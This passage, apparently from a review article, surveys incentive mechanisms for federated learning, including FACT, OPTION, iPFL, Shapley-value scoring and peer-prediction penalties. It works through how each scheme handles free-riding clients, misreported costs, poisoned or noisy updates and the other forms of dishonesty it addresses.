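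Bornstein and colleagues also simulated ten hospitals that train a model to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Each hospital's best amount was 801 images. FACT reduced the average loss by about 66 percent compared with training alone, and hospitals again did best by reporting honestly. The researchers imagine a small hospital that exaggerates its costs to avoid collecting data. That hospital probably knows that its costs are higher than most, so it would gain by understating them in a FACT contest.

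No client in these experiments changed its behavior in response to a price. The evidence that FACT eliminates free-riding is a graph showing that the fine plus the data cost is lowest when a client contributes the agreed amount of data, as the formula implies.

### What the server has to take on trust

FACT gives clients a reason to report their costs honestly, but the fee depends on how many samples they use, and the algorithm doesn't check those numbers. A client that uses no data and reports 1,000 samples pays a fee of only 0.29. It gets a model trained on the other clients' 400 samples, so its loss is 2.79, compared with 20 for an honest client that loses the contest. The server also needs a value for A, which depends on the training noise.

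The scheme assumes that clients do not collude and that they are selfish rather than malicious. Clients that compare costs can work out what to report. A client that uses 100 samples with false labels pays the same fee and has the same chance of a reward as an honest client that uses 100 samples. Bornstein and colleagues add that clients must trust the server, which holds the money and runs the contest.

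The theory also assumes that all clients have the same kind of data, so a sample is worth the same regardless of who supplies it. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, tested this with handwritten characters from two clients, keeping the total number of samples fixed and varying each client's share. The model did better on a client's own characters when that client supplied more of the data. FACT's fee counts every sample from the others at full value, so it can overcharge a client whose data differ from theirs.

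### Payments between clients

The fine and the fee both target the amount of data each client would use alone. Other researchers have looked for payments that lead to the best outcome for the clients as a group.

Tang and Wong (2021), in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, consider organizations that train a model for their own use. The server is an outside coordinator that doesn't own the model, so it has no reason to pay anyone. Tang and Wong compare the work of training to a radio broadcast, a public good that anyone in range can use without leaving less for others. The organizations decide how much computing power to provide before a deadline. More power allows more rounds, but the server waits for the slowest organization in every round, so all of them have to keep pace.

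Each organization tells the server how many rounds it wants and names a price per round. The server averages the requested numbers of rounds and calculates how much computing power each organization needs to provide. It arranges the organizations in a circle, and for every round, each one receives the price named by the next organization minus the price named by the one after that. If three organizations name prices of 5, 3 and 1, the first and third each receive 2 per round and the second pays 4. The transfers always add up to zero, and with at least three organizations, no organization's price affects its own transfer.

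At equilibrium, the transfers make every organization want the same number of rounds. For each organization, the value of a further round plus its transfer equals the cost of that round. The transfers sum to zero across organizations, so the total value of a further round equals its total cost, which is the condition for the best outcome for the group.

Tang and Wong simulated ten organizations using MNIST. When all ten valued the model equally, none paid another. When half valued an improvement four times as much as the other half did, the half that valued it more paid the others to keep training. The organizations can arrive at these payments by exchanging messages, without revealing their costs, but the proof assumes that they all follow the prescribed rule for updating their messages.

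The participation condition is weaker here than in FACT. Tang and Wong prove that every organization does at least as well as it would with no training, so a hospital that could train a good model by itself might prefer to do that. They also assume that organizations provide the computing power the server assigns, so a free-rider could send back the old model on time and collect its transfer.

Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, base transfers on what clients spend on data. Each client receives

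β · (its data cost − the average data cost of the others)

and pays if the result is negative. When all clients have the same cost per sample, the best β is 1 − 1/n for n clients, or 0.8 for five. Suppose four clients supply 100 samples each and a fifth supplies none. The free-rider pays 8 and each of the others receives 2. All five then have a loss of 10.5, because the transfers split the total data cost equally.

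An extra sample now costs the client that supplies it only 0.02 instead of 0.1, since the other four cover the rest. The clients settle at about 224 samples in total, or 45 each, which is the best amount for the group. Murhekar and colleagues prove more generally that if every client supplies some data at equilibrium, the result maximizes a whole family of measures, ranging from the clients' average benefit to the benefit of the worst-off client.

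The weakness is that everyone has to know every client's costs. If a client claimed a cost of 0.4 per sample instead of its true 0.1, its 100 samples would appear to cost 40, and the others would have to compensate it for money it never spent. Murhekar and colleagues argue that costs are often public, for example when clients label images from a public data set and the price of labeling is well known.

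They tested the transfers with 10 clients on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, with 100 training images per client. They measured welfare, which is accuracy minus data cost, added up over the clients:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, all clients use all their data | 4.909 | 4.582 |
| Clients choose how much to use, no payments | 5.340 | 5.681 |
| Clients choose, with payments | 5.459 | 5.891 |

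Most of the improvement over FedAvg came from letting clients use less data. The payments added another 2 percent on MNIST and 4 percent on CIFAR-10. FedAvg's clients had no choice about how much data to use, so the comparison provides little evidence about how payments would work against free-riders.

Procaccia and colleagues study clients with unlike data. Each client wants a model that is accurate enough on its own kind of data and gains nothing from further accuracy. Free-riding can be especially harmful in this setting. For example, one clinic might see mainly disease A and another mainly disease B, with the other disease making up 2 percent of each clinic's cases. If both contribute, a single case from each will usually cover both diseases. If one free-rides, the other needs an average of about 50 cases to find one example of its rare disease.

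In one scheme, clients describe their data to a planner, which calculates a cheap combination of samples that gives everyone a good enough model. Without payments, a client could misdescribe its data to be asked for fewer samples. The planner therefore pays each client exactly what its samples cost, so the client doesn't care how many it has to supply. It only wants the model to work on its data, and an honest report guarantees that.

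The scheme is therefore truthful, or strategy-proof, as Procaccia and colleagues call it. They also prove that, with two clients, any truthful scheme must set a client's payment to its cost plus a constant, as this one does, if the client's report affects its payment only through the sample counts and the planner's calculation leaves enough slack.

The planner then has to fund these payments. If five clients each supply 100 samples at a cost of 0.1 per sample, it owes them 50. It can recover some of this with a fixed charge, since the constant in the payment can be negative, but a client will leave if the charge is higher than the cost of the data it would need on its own. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that truthfulness in this setting requires some outside funding or cost sharing.

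FACT guards against clients lying about their private costs and assumes that everyone's data are alike. The scheme by Procaccia and colleagues guards against clients lying about their data and assumes that the planner knows their costs. Neither scheme ensures that clients actually use the samples they agreed to. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest cryptographic proofs or records that an auditor can check.

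Doshi and colleagues face the same conflict between truthfulness and budget balance. In one of their schemes, clients that supply less data than average pay those that supply more. The payments balance, and everyone supplying all their data is an equilibrium, but clients may gain by misreporting their contributions. Another version pays clients so that reporting honestly is their best choice if the others do too, but its payments don't balance and clients supply only part of their data.

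### Clients that compete with each other

All these schemes assume that a client doesn't mind if the others get a better model, but companies in the same market might mind. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models two firms whose products improve with more data. If the firms form a federation, both products improve by the same amount, which depends on the combined data. Customers then choose between the products by quality and price.

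Using data costs nothing in this model, and each firm does best by contributing everything it has, so a fine for contributing less than agreed would have no effect. The free-rider is the firm with less data, and it always wants to federate. The firm with more data has to weigh a better product against a stronger rival, and it agrees only if the products are different enough or the gap in data is small enough.

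Meng and colleagues measure how easily customers can replace one product with the other on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In one of their examples, the larger firm has 30 units of data, the smaller one has 10, and quality rises with the square root of the data. Their condition then implies that the larger firm will federate if the products score below about 0.48. If the larger firm has 100 units, the limit falls to about 0.13, because the smaller firm's data would add little to the larger firm's product, while federating would greatly improve the smaller firm's product.

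The smaller firm can offer the larger one a subsidy, which works as long as the smaller firm gains more from federating than the larger firm loses. With 30 and 10 units of data, this holds up to a score of about 0.78. Above that, federating would mainly intensify the competition, and the two firms together would earn less than if they had trained separately, so no payment between them could make both better off. Meng and colleagues find that customers also gain whenever the firms federate without a subsidy, because the better products outweigh the higher prices.

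The firms in this model can choose only whether to join and how much data to share. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) allow clients to alter their updates as well. They find that rational clients can benefit from distorting their updates so heavily that the joint model fails to learn. They design schemes that make honest updates the better choice and allow learning about as good as under full cooperation.

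## Charging for the model and paying for updates

ICL and FACT bill all clients on the same timetable. Federations of phones or sensors often can't keep to a shared schedule, because a single client on a bad connection would hold up the rest. In asynchronous federated learning, clients upload when they can, and the server updates the model with whatever has arrived. At any moment, clients hold different versions of the model. A client that never uploads is hard to tell from a slow one, and it can keep downloading new versions.

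One approach is to charge for every download and pay for every upload. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (Lyu, Yu et al., 2019) describes an early scheme of this kind that uses points instead of money. One point buys one gradient, the change another party proposes for one of the model's parameters. Each party starts with points equal to its sharing level (the fraction of its gradients it is willing to release) times the number of parameters times the number of other parties. With five parties and a million parameters, a party that shares a tenth starts with 400,000 points. Parties earn more points when others download their gradients. A party that shares nothing starts with no points and cannot earn any, so it cannot download gradients.

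The points depend on how many gradients a party supplies, whatever their quality. Lyu and colleagues therefore have the parties test each other before training, and a party leaves the group if most of the others rate it too low. Lyu and colleagues assume that every party follows the protocol honestly.

*OPTION* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for asynchronous training, also has clients buy access to the model with credits they earn by contributing. The credits work like money in its formulas, since fees, rewards and costs are all in the same unit. In each round the server sets a new download fee for every client, picks the clients that will receive the current model, and later sets a reward for those that upload an update. A client that doesn't get to send its update keeps it and adds a reduced-weight copy to its next one.

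### Three constraints on the prices

The first constraint is that a client must not lose by taking part. Its profit is the reward minus the fee and its costs. What the model is worth to the client doesn't count, unlike in ICL, where clients accept a fee because they value the joint model. The server in OPTION therefore has to cover a contributor's costs in full. (The formula from which Pan and colleagues derive their prices adds the transmission cost to the client's profit, where it should presumably subtract it.)

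The second constraint is that total rewards minus total fees, across all clients and rounds, must not exceed a fixed budget. This is looser than the usual budget balance, because the server may spend outside money.

The third, the non-arbitrage condition, ties the fee to the cost of producing an update:

fee ≥ M(version gap)

M is the estimated cost of an update for a client whose model is a given number of versions behind. The condition comes from the law of one price, under which the same good should cost the same however one obtains it. A client can get the next model by doing its share of the work or by paying for the download. If the work costs 10 and the download costs 6, the client saves 4 by not working.

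Suppose the fee is 10 and producing an update also costs 10. A contributor then needs a reward of at least 20 to cover both, and at a reward of 20 the server loses 10 on each contributor. A client that downloads the model and sends nothing pays 10 and gets no reward. It may still accept this if the model is worth more than 10 to it, and its fee covers the server's loss on one contributor.

*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) lets clients choose between training, buying the finished model and staying out. A non-profit platform passes all the buyers' payments on to the clients that train. A buyer's profit is the value of the model minus its price.

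OPTION's arbitrage condition only compares working with paying. In model pricing, arbitrage usually means combining cheaper copies of a model to avoid paying for a better one. Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018), in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, consider a broker that sells copies of a model with random noise added, at lower prices for noisier copies. A buyer can average two equally noisy copies to get one with half the variance, so if a noisy copy costs 10, nobody would pay more than 20 for a copy with half its variance.

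It also depends on an estimate of M, because clients might lie about their costs. Pan and colleagues estimate M from the improvement in the model's test accuracy, which introduces its own errors. If M were proportional to the accuracy a client gains by updating its copy, the client couldn't save money by waiting. At a price of 1 per percentage point, a client that goes from 10 to 50 percent and then to 80 percent pays 40 and then 30, the same total of 70 that it would pay if it downloaded only at the end.

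Late in training, though, accuracy is a poor stand-in for cost, because a round takes as much computing power when accuracy barely moves as it did at the start. The lowest permitted fee would then fall towards zero while the cost of contributing stayed the same, so skipping the work would again be cheaper.

### From long-run limits to prices for each round

The budget covers all of training, so money spent in one round is unavailable later, and the server doesn't know the network conditions or costs of later rounds in advance. OPTION handles this with running tallies of violations, which Pan and colleagues call queues. The technique comes from communication networks, where the queues held data packets waiting for transmission.

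The budget tally works as follows. In the experiments the allowance is 200 per round. The server adds any overspending to the tally and subtracts any underspending, but never goes below zero:

| Round | Rewards minus fees | Tally at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 60 |
| 2 | 230 | 90 |
| 3 | 150 | 40 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 |

Each client has a similar tally, which grows when the client loses money in a round and shrinks when the client profits. A third kind of tally adds up the differences between the fees and the estimated update costs.

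In every round the server chooses the prices that make the following sum as small as possible:

μ · (change in model loss) + (budget tally) · (overspending) + (arbitrage tallies) · (gaps between fee and update cost) − (client tallies) · (client profits)

The tallies act as weights. With a budget tally of 0, overspending by 50 adds nothing to the sum, so the server can spend freely if that improves the model. With a tally of 90, the same overspending adds 4,500, and the server will probably raise fees or cut rewards. The constant μ sets the weight of the model's quality relative to the tallies. The server needs no forecast because it bases its current strictness on past violations.

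This flexibility means that single rounds can break the constraints. A client that has lost money for several rounds gets larger rewards later, but if it leaves first, it never recovers the loss. The problem is worse if the client also cares about the model. Meghrazi and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, find that clients can do worse for hundreds of rounds than they would by training alone. They also prove that too strict a cap on this shortfall makes everyone stop contributing, so they enforce their guarantee only after a grace period announced in advance. OPTION's client tallies would not show such a shortfall, since they record only money and costs.

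The formal condition allows any fee at or above the update cost, but the arbitrage tally adds the size of the gap in either direction, so a fee above the cost counts as much as one equally far below it. The tally can also only grow, which is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' proof that the sum of all the tallies stays under a bound that shrinks as training gets longer.

### How the server selects clients

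Choosing the best set of clients along with the prices would take too long, so the server works in steps. It first sets the fees as if every client were going to receive the model. Then it gives each client a chance of selection that falls steeply as the client's cost c rises:

chance = e^(−gap − c) / (sum of the same expression over all clients)

The gap is how far the client's version lags behind the current model. Three clients with equal gaps and costs of 1, 2 and 6 have about a 73, 27 and 0.5 percent chance of receiving the model. Costs vary far more in the experiments, so the client with the lowest cost in a round would have nearly all the probability. The chances also add up to 1, which means that the server would send the model to an average of one client per round if it followed the formula literally. The experiments presumably scaled the chances up.

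Pan and colleagues say that the rule favors clients with old versions, to make selection fairer. But if the version gap is positive, the formula does the opposite, because a larger gap lowers a client's chance of selection. As printed, the sum in the denominator uses the client's own gap in every term, so the gap cancels out and only the cost matters. Anyone implementing OPTION would have to choose which rule to use, and the choice affects who gets to contribute. For example, a client on a poor connection has high costs and an old version, so it would rarely receive the model under the formula.

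After selection, the server sets the rewards. When profits are linear in the prices, a direct formula gives both the fee and the reward, so the calculation is fast.

### The experiment

Pan and colleagues simulated 80 clients with a total budget of 40,000, enough for 200 rounds at 200 each. They used the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but is larger and harder. They assumed that better prices bring more updates, by making each client's chance of uploading rise linearly with its profit instead of having clients decide whether to upload.

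Of the three rival schemes, only OIMAF is an incentive scheme for asynchronous training. FRAD uses clients' contributions and reputation to detect free-riders in ordinary synchronous training. ANALYTICS, the method of *Dynamic Pricing for Client Recruitment in Federated Learning* (2022), pays clients to sign up before training starts and raises its offer as the deadline approaches. A fourth method, NCX-OPTION, is a variant of OPTION with a different formula for the model's quality.

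The table gives two accuracies in percent for each data set. The first is for the server's model and the second is the average over the copies that the clients hold after 200 rounds.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTION | 93.76 / 93.41 | 85.25 / 81.65 | 40.95 / 32.90 |
| NCX-OPTION | 91.27 / 91.43 | 82.33 / 75.73 | 42.47 / 33.77 |
| OIMAF | 92.42 / 89.87 | 81.08 / 73.34 | 36.92 / 29.33 |
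| ANALYTICS | 91.90 / 90.68 | 72.21 / 69.32 | 31.63 / 27.50 |
| FRAD | 90.93 / 87.59 | 78.35 / 68.74 | 24.49 / 23.92 |

OPTION outperformed all three alternatives on every data set. On CIFAR-10, its global model was about four percentage points better than OIMAF's and the clients' own copies were about eight points better, so its clients probably had more recent versions of the model. The headline improvement of "at least 3.01%" is the relative gain for the clients' copies on MNIST, where OPTION scored 93.41 and ANALYTICS 90.68.

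The experiments compared OPTION only with other incentive schemes, not with FedAvg or asynchronous training without payments, so they don't show whether its prices improve on charging nothing.

Pan and colleagues measure free-riding by the number of "offline devices", meaning clients that don't upload. They calculate this number by checking which clients' prices satisfy the no-loss and non-arbitrage conditions. OPTION did 23.97 percent better than the next best method, which they present in the abstract as an increase in valid updates. But OPTION sets its prices to satisfy both conditions, while the other methods don't aim for non-arbitrage. The measure also doesn't distinguish a free-rider from an honest client whose reward is too low to cover a bad connection. They don't report how many of the 80 clients were free-riders, if any, and no client sent a fake update to collect a reward.

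At the smaller of two settings for μ, OPTION's budget tally stayed below 5 at the end of training, while the other methods' tallies reached at least 20. Both figures are small compared with the allowance of 200 per round. OPTION also calculated its prices in about a quarter of FRAD's time and a seventh of OIMAF's.

### A market where clients pay each other

In OPTION, clients trade with the server, which needs a budget. In iPFL, the system from *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the server needs no budget because clients buy models from each other. iPFL is a form of personalized federated learning, in which every client ends up with its own model. A client can import other clients' models to improve its own, and it pays for each one. The server only coordinates, and the payments always add up to zero.

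At the start, each client reports how many samples it has (N), how eager it is for more data (K), and how much it dislikes sharing its model (c). The last number is a cost that the client bears each time another client imports its model. Importing models trained on x samples in total gives a client a gain of

√(K/N) − √(K/(N + x))

The gain grows with x, but each additional model adds less. A client with K = 0 gains nothing from others' data and is only a seller.

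Zhang and colleagues describe clients choosing whose models to import, but in the algorithm the server chooses for them, using the reported numbers. It adds a seller's model if the extra gain for the buyer is larger than the seller's cost plus a mismatch term. The mismatch is the distance between the two clients' models, scaled up when the seller has more data than the buyer. The buyer then pays

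price = (buyer's extra gain from this model) − (mismatch)

Suppose a buyer has 100 samples and K = 10,000, and the server picks two sellers for it, each with a sharing cost of 0.2:

| Seller | Samples | Extra gain | Mismatch | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| B | 500 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |

The buyer gains 6.67 in total and pays 1.62, so it keeps 5.05, and both sellers earn more than their cost. In general, nobody loses in any round if the reports are honest. The server never picks a seller whose price would be below its cost, and because gains diminish, the extra gains from the individual models never add up to more than the total gain. This guarantee is stronger than OPTION's, which holds only in the long run.

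Clients pay in every round before they receive the combined model, so collecting fees is simpler than in ICL, where participants already have the new model when the server calculates their fees. A client that refuses to pay leaves and keeps the best model it has had so far.

### Dishonest participants in iPFL

A seller's reported cost determines whether a sale takes place but doesn't directly affect the price. If seller A claimed a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.2, it would lose this buyer. Zhang and colleagues prove that overstating the cost never raises a client's profit in a round. Understating it could bring in buyers that pay less than the true cost.

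They also ran a test on CIFAR-10 in which one client lied. Honest reporting gave it a utility (its gain minus its sharing costs and net payments) of 617. Its utility fell to 0 when it claimed at least double its true cost or ten times its true amount of data. When it claimed a tenth of its data, it made a loss of 513 and its accuracy fell from 75.4 to 66.9 percent. The server probably bought models for it that it didn't need, because a client that seems to have little data also seems to need a lot of it.

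Smaller lies about data are another matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that a client that claims an unlimited amount of data finds no buyers, since the mismatch grows in proportion to the claim while the buyer's gain levels off. Between the truth and such a claim, a lie can pay. In the example, seller A could claim the following:

| A's claimed samples | Extra gain | Mismatch | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
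| 300 (true) | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 600 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 2.42 | 3.00 | no sale |

Doubling the claim raises A's income from this buyer by a third. The experiment tested only a tenfold exaggeration, which also fails in this example. The buyer could also lie, reporting K as 8,100 instead of 10,000 to get the same two models for 1.37 instead of 1.62. The proof of truthfulness covers only the cost of sharing.

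The mismatch term also protects against malicious clients. A damaged model is usually far from the others, so the server doesn't pick it, without anyone having to test it. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each with one attacker: shuffling the update, reversing its sign, setting all its values equal and replacing it with random noise. Of the five methods they compared, only iPFL lowered the attacker's utility while keeping the other clients' accuracy high.

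All four attacks make a client's model differ from its partners' models. A free-rider that returns the model it last received would have a small mismatch, because that model already resembles them. The price also depends on the amount of data a client claims to have used, so the free-rider could earn money without training. The price does not depend on whether an imported model improves the buyer's accuracy. An honest client with unusual data, however, has a high mismatch and earns less.

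### Results of the model market

Zhang and colleagues compared iPFL with seven other methods, including FedAvg, on nine image and text classification settings and two tests with language models. Its accuracy was similar to or better than that of the other methods, and its average utility was always the highest.

In one of the language-model tests, six clients trained models to judge the sentiment of financial texts, with two clients on each of three data sets. Average utility was 96.5 with iPFL and 45.9 with FedAvg and the other sharing methods. On the hardest data set, clients reached 43 percent accuracy alone, 52 percent with FedAvg and 56 percent with iPFL. On the easiest, they reached 84.0 percent alone and 85.5 percent with iPFL, a difference well within the variation between clients.

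The lead in average utility comes from the server's choice of which models to share. The server aims to raise total utility, so it leaves out exchanges that would lower it, whereas FedAvg shares everything with everyone, including clients that gain little from it. The payments add up to zero, so they can't change the average, but they affect how the gains are spread. In a second language-model test, which mixed finance and programming clients, the other methods left some clients worse off than if they had trained alone.

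The last simulation ran a market of 12 clients for 20 rounds. Some clients bought and sold models, some only bought, some only sold, and attackers offered models with random parameters. Buyers ended up with better models, sellers ended up with money, and nobody bought from the attackers. The researchers fixed these roles by setting each client's K and c, with an infinite sharing cost for clients that only bought, so the clients did not choose their own strategies.

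iPFL also assumes that the same clients stay throughout, with the same data and the same needs. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a buyer may leave once it has a good enough model. Its sellers then lose the income, and the server has to recalculate who shares with whom.

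## Measuring what each client contributed

A fee or fine can only be as accurate as the measurement it is based on. The sample counts and model distances that FACT and iPFL use don't show whether a client did any training. For better evidence, a server can test each client's model, measure how much the client improves the joint model, or compare the clients' updates with each other.

### Testing each client's model

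In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), the server measures the loss of each client's model on 200 private examples every round. If the loss is below 2.5, the client receives 10 and the server includes its model in an unweighted average. Otherwise the client receives nothing and the server discards its model. Training costs the client 2. Unlike ICL, this scheme keeps bad updates out of the joint model from the start.

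"Bayesian" here means that the server knows what share of the clients is malicious but not which ones. The payment rule does not use that share.

According to the first theorem, a client whose honest updates pass the test with probability p has an expected profit of 10p − 2, so joining is profitable when p is above 0.2. In the experiments, honest clients earned an average of 7.56 to 7.79 per round, which means that about 96 to 98 percent of their updates passed.

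The second theorem concerns attacks. A poisoned update that passes with probability q earns 10q − 2 on average. If the attack raises the test loss so much that q is close to zero, the client loses about 2, while a client that stays out loses nothing. Poisoning is then a dominated strategy, meaning another choice is always better.

The condition on the attack is important. If the joint model has a loss of 0.1, an attacker could send a model with a loss of 2.4, collect its 10, and have the model included in the average. The theorem also covers only money, so it leaves out whatever else the attacker gains from the damage. This omission matters only for accepted updates, since rejected ones do no damage. In the experiments, the joint model stayed accurate even with half the clients flipping labels, but those clients attacked in every round regardless of the cost.

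### How a free-rider passes the test

Both theorems assume that a client sends either an honest update or a poisoned one. A free-rider that returns the model it received sends neither, and does almost no computation.

Assume that the loss is mean cross-entropy, the usual choice for image classification. For each image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A model that guesses uniformly over ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, so its loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. That is below the threshold. With example losses for the other clients, the profits are:

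| Client | Cost | Test loss | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | 2 | 0.50 | 10 | 8 |
| Sends a poisoned model that fails | 2 | 4.00 | 0 | −2 |
| Returns the received model | about 0 | 0.55 | 10 | about 10 |
| Sends a model that guesses uniformly | about 0 | 2.30 | 10 | about 10 |

A free-rider earns 2 more than an honest client, whatever the others do, if the received model has a loss below 2.5. This can be true from the first round, because an untrained network usually guesses almost uniformly. If all 100 clients in the experiment free-rode for all 40 rounds, the server would pay out 40,000 and still have the untrained model.

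The server could instead pay only for models that improve on the one it sent out. This would exclude a client that returns the model unchanged, but it makes the measurement harder. When a model is 97 percent accurate, its score on 200 random images has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and an honest update late in training may improve it by much less. Testing the old and new models on the same images removes some of the noise, but the server would probably still need more test data or an average over many rounds. Commey and colleagues leave adjustable thresholds to future work.

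The server can also check the training itself. *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning* (Huang, Talbi and colleagues, 2020) describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor in which the server can certify the code that a client runs. This would show that the client had trained, but not that its data was good.

### Measuring the effect on the joint model

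The leave-one-out score is the joint model's quality with a client minus its quality without that client. Unlike a test of the client's model alone, it accounts for what the other clients have already supplied. The Shapley value averages the improvement from adding the client over all orders in which the clients could join.

Suppose clients 1 and 2 have similar data and client 3 has a different kind. The server averages the updates of every possible group and finds these gains in test accuracy, in percentage points:

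| Group | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 alone | 30 |
| 2 alone | 30 |
| 3 alone | 20 |
| 1 and 2 | 36 |
| 1 and 3 | 50 |
| 2 and 3 | 50 |
| All three | 56 |

Three clients can join in six orders:

| Order | Client 1 adds | Client 2 adds | Client 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 30 | 20 |
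| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The leave-one-out scores are 6, 6 and 20. Clients 1 and 2 get little credit because either could replace the other, although the joint model would lose 36 points if both left. The Shapley values add up to the full gain of 56. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that the Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the full gain, gives equal scores to clients that contribute equally, gives zero to a client that adds nothing, and gives each client the sum of its separate scores when the server adds two measures of quality together.

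A free-rider does worse here than under a fixed threshold. If it returns the old model, it pulls the average back towards that model, so its score is usually zero or negative.

The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of clients, since three clients form seven groups and 20 form more than a million. The server can avoid training a separate model for each group by averaging the updates it already has and testing the result. GTG-Shapley, one of the approximations that Pejo and colleagues test, reduces the work further. It skips rounds in which the joint model barely improves, samples only some of the orders in which clients can be added, and stops working through an order when the remaining clients add little.

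A client can sometimes increase its total Shapley value by joining several times under different names, although Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) suggest in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* that the Shapley value's properties are useful against such clients. Suppose two clients have interchangeable data, and either one alone would produce the full gain of 30. Each gets 15. If one of them registers twice, there are three interchangeable participants with 10 each, so that client gets 20.

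Huang and colleagues tested whether such scores expose malicious clients. Four clients trained on 6,000 photographs each from CIFAR-10, and up to three of them flipped between 10 and 100 percent of their labels. The researchers compared the leave-one-out score, a "reputation" score that counts how often a client improved the joint model, and the Shapley value. All three gave honest clients higher scores on average. The Shapley value separated the two groups most clearly and the leave-one-out score least clearly. With three attackers, the leave-one-out score was almost the same whether they flipped 10 or 50 percent of their labels.

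### Comparing clients with each other

A server without test data can measure contributions by comparing the clients' updates with each other. The idea comes from peer prediction, a method for rewarding honest ratings when nobody can check the truth. It pays each rater according to how well their rating predicts the ratings of others.

Dorner and colleagues apply it to competitors that gain when the others' models are bad. They first study a single round in which the clients jointly estimate an average. Each client pays a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its update and the average update, and receives an equal share of the penalties that the other clients pay:

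payment = C · (own squared distance − average squared distance of the others)

The constant C sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five clients send 10, 11, 9, 10 and 15, and C is 1. The average is 11, and the squared distances from it are 1, 0, 4, 1 and 16. The fifth client pays its own squared distance minus the average of the other four, which is 16 − 6/4 = 14.5. The other four receive 4.25, 5.5, 0.5 and 4.25. The payments always add up to zero.

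Without payments, a competitor gains from adding random noise to its update. It knows the noise and can subtract it from the average it gets back, so only the others suffer. With N clients, noise of variance s² raises the others' squared error by s²/N². It also raises the client's penalty by C·s²·(N − 1)²/N², of which C·s²/N² comes back because the others' penalties rise too. The penalty outweighs the gain if

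C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

The threshold is one fifteenth for five clients and one third for three. Dorner and colleagues prove that above it, honesty is a Nash equilibrium with an expected payment of zero. The proof also covers clients that shift their updates in a particular direction.

The equilibrium depends on the other clients being honest. If three of the five clients agree to send 15 and the two honest ones send 10, the average moves to 13, so each honest client pays 3.75 and each colluder receives 2.5. Dorner and colleagues expect the scheme to withstand small groups of colluders, but not groups large enough to move the average. They also assume that clients value money and accuracy on the same scale, and that all clients draw their data from a common source, so no client knows in advance whether its data will be unusual.

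In training over many rounds, a large enough penalty provably makes adding almost no noise each client's best choice, whatever the other clients do. But the proof assumes that clients can add only random noise whose size they choose in advance, and that the loss function has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks.

Dorner and colleagues also designed a version without money, in which the server sends a noisier estimate to clients whose updates look suspicious. They later found an error in its proof while using a language model to translate the paper into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A client that ignores the joint estimate and uses only its own data isn't affected by the server's noise, so it can distort its updates without limit. The corrected theorem assumes that clients rely on the joint estimate at least a little. The version with payments doesn't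 need this assumption.

### Clients that exaggerate or add noise

Clients that don't compete can also have a reason to distort their updates. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients that want different values for the model's only parameter. Honest training settles on 1.25. If client 1, whose ideal value is 0, triples its updates, training settles on about 0.94. Client 1's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of client 3, whose ideal value is 2, rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

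Their payment rule compares the lengths of the updates rather than their distance from the average:

payment = C · (own squared length − average squared length of the others)

If three honest clients all send updates with a squared length of 4, nobody pays. If one client triples its update, the squared length becomes 36, so that client pays 32C and the others receive 16C each. Chakarov and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, a client can gain almost nothing by being dishonest, and its best update is close to the honest one. They allow the clients' true updates to point in different directions but limit how much the lengths may differ, which limits what honest clients pay.

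They tested the rule with three simulated clients, one of which enlarged its updates by a fixed factor. On handwriting and Shakespeare's text, this client's utility fell as the factor rose, if C was large enough. On a set of tweets, enlarging the updates brought little gain even without payments.

Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, consider clients that add noise to their updates because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from an update. A client bears the full privacy risk of its own update but only part of the harm that its noise does to the joint model, so it adds too much. The server cannot see how much noise a client added, so it charges each client in proportion to the squared distance between its model and the average, and refunds a fixed amount so that payments balance on average.

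In this scheme, the expected squared distance depends only on noise. For a single parameter, if five clients all add noise with a variance of 1, each has an expected squared distance of 0.80. If one client raises its variance to 4, its expected squared distance rises to 2.72. The calculation effectively assumes that the clients' data would lead them all to the same model before they add noise.

The server also needs to know how much each client cares about privacy, since this determines the right amount of noise. Hong and Duan first assume that the server already knows this, perhaps from earlier projects. They then let clients report whether their concern is high or low, and add a reward for honest reports. To show that honesty is best, they compare it with cases in which all clients lie in the same way. This comparison does not cover the case in which one client lies while the rest are honest.

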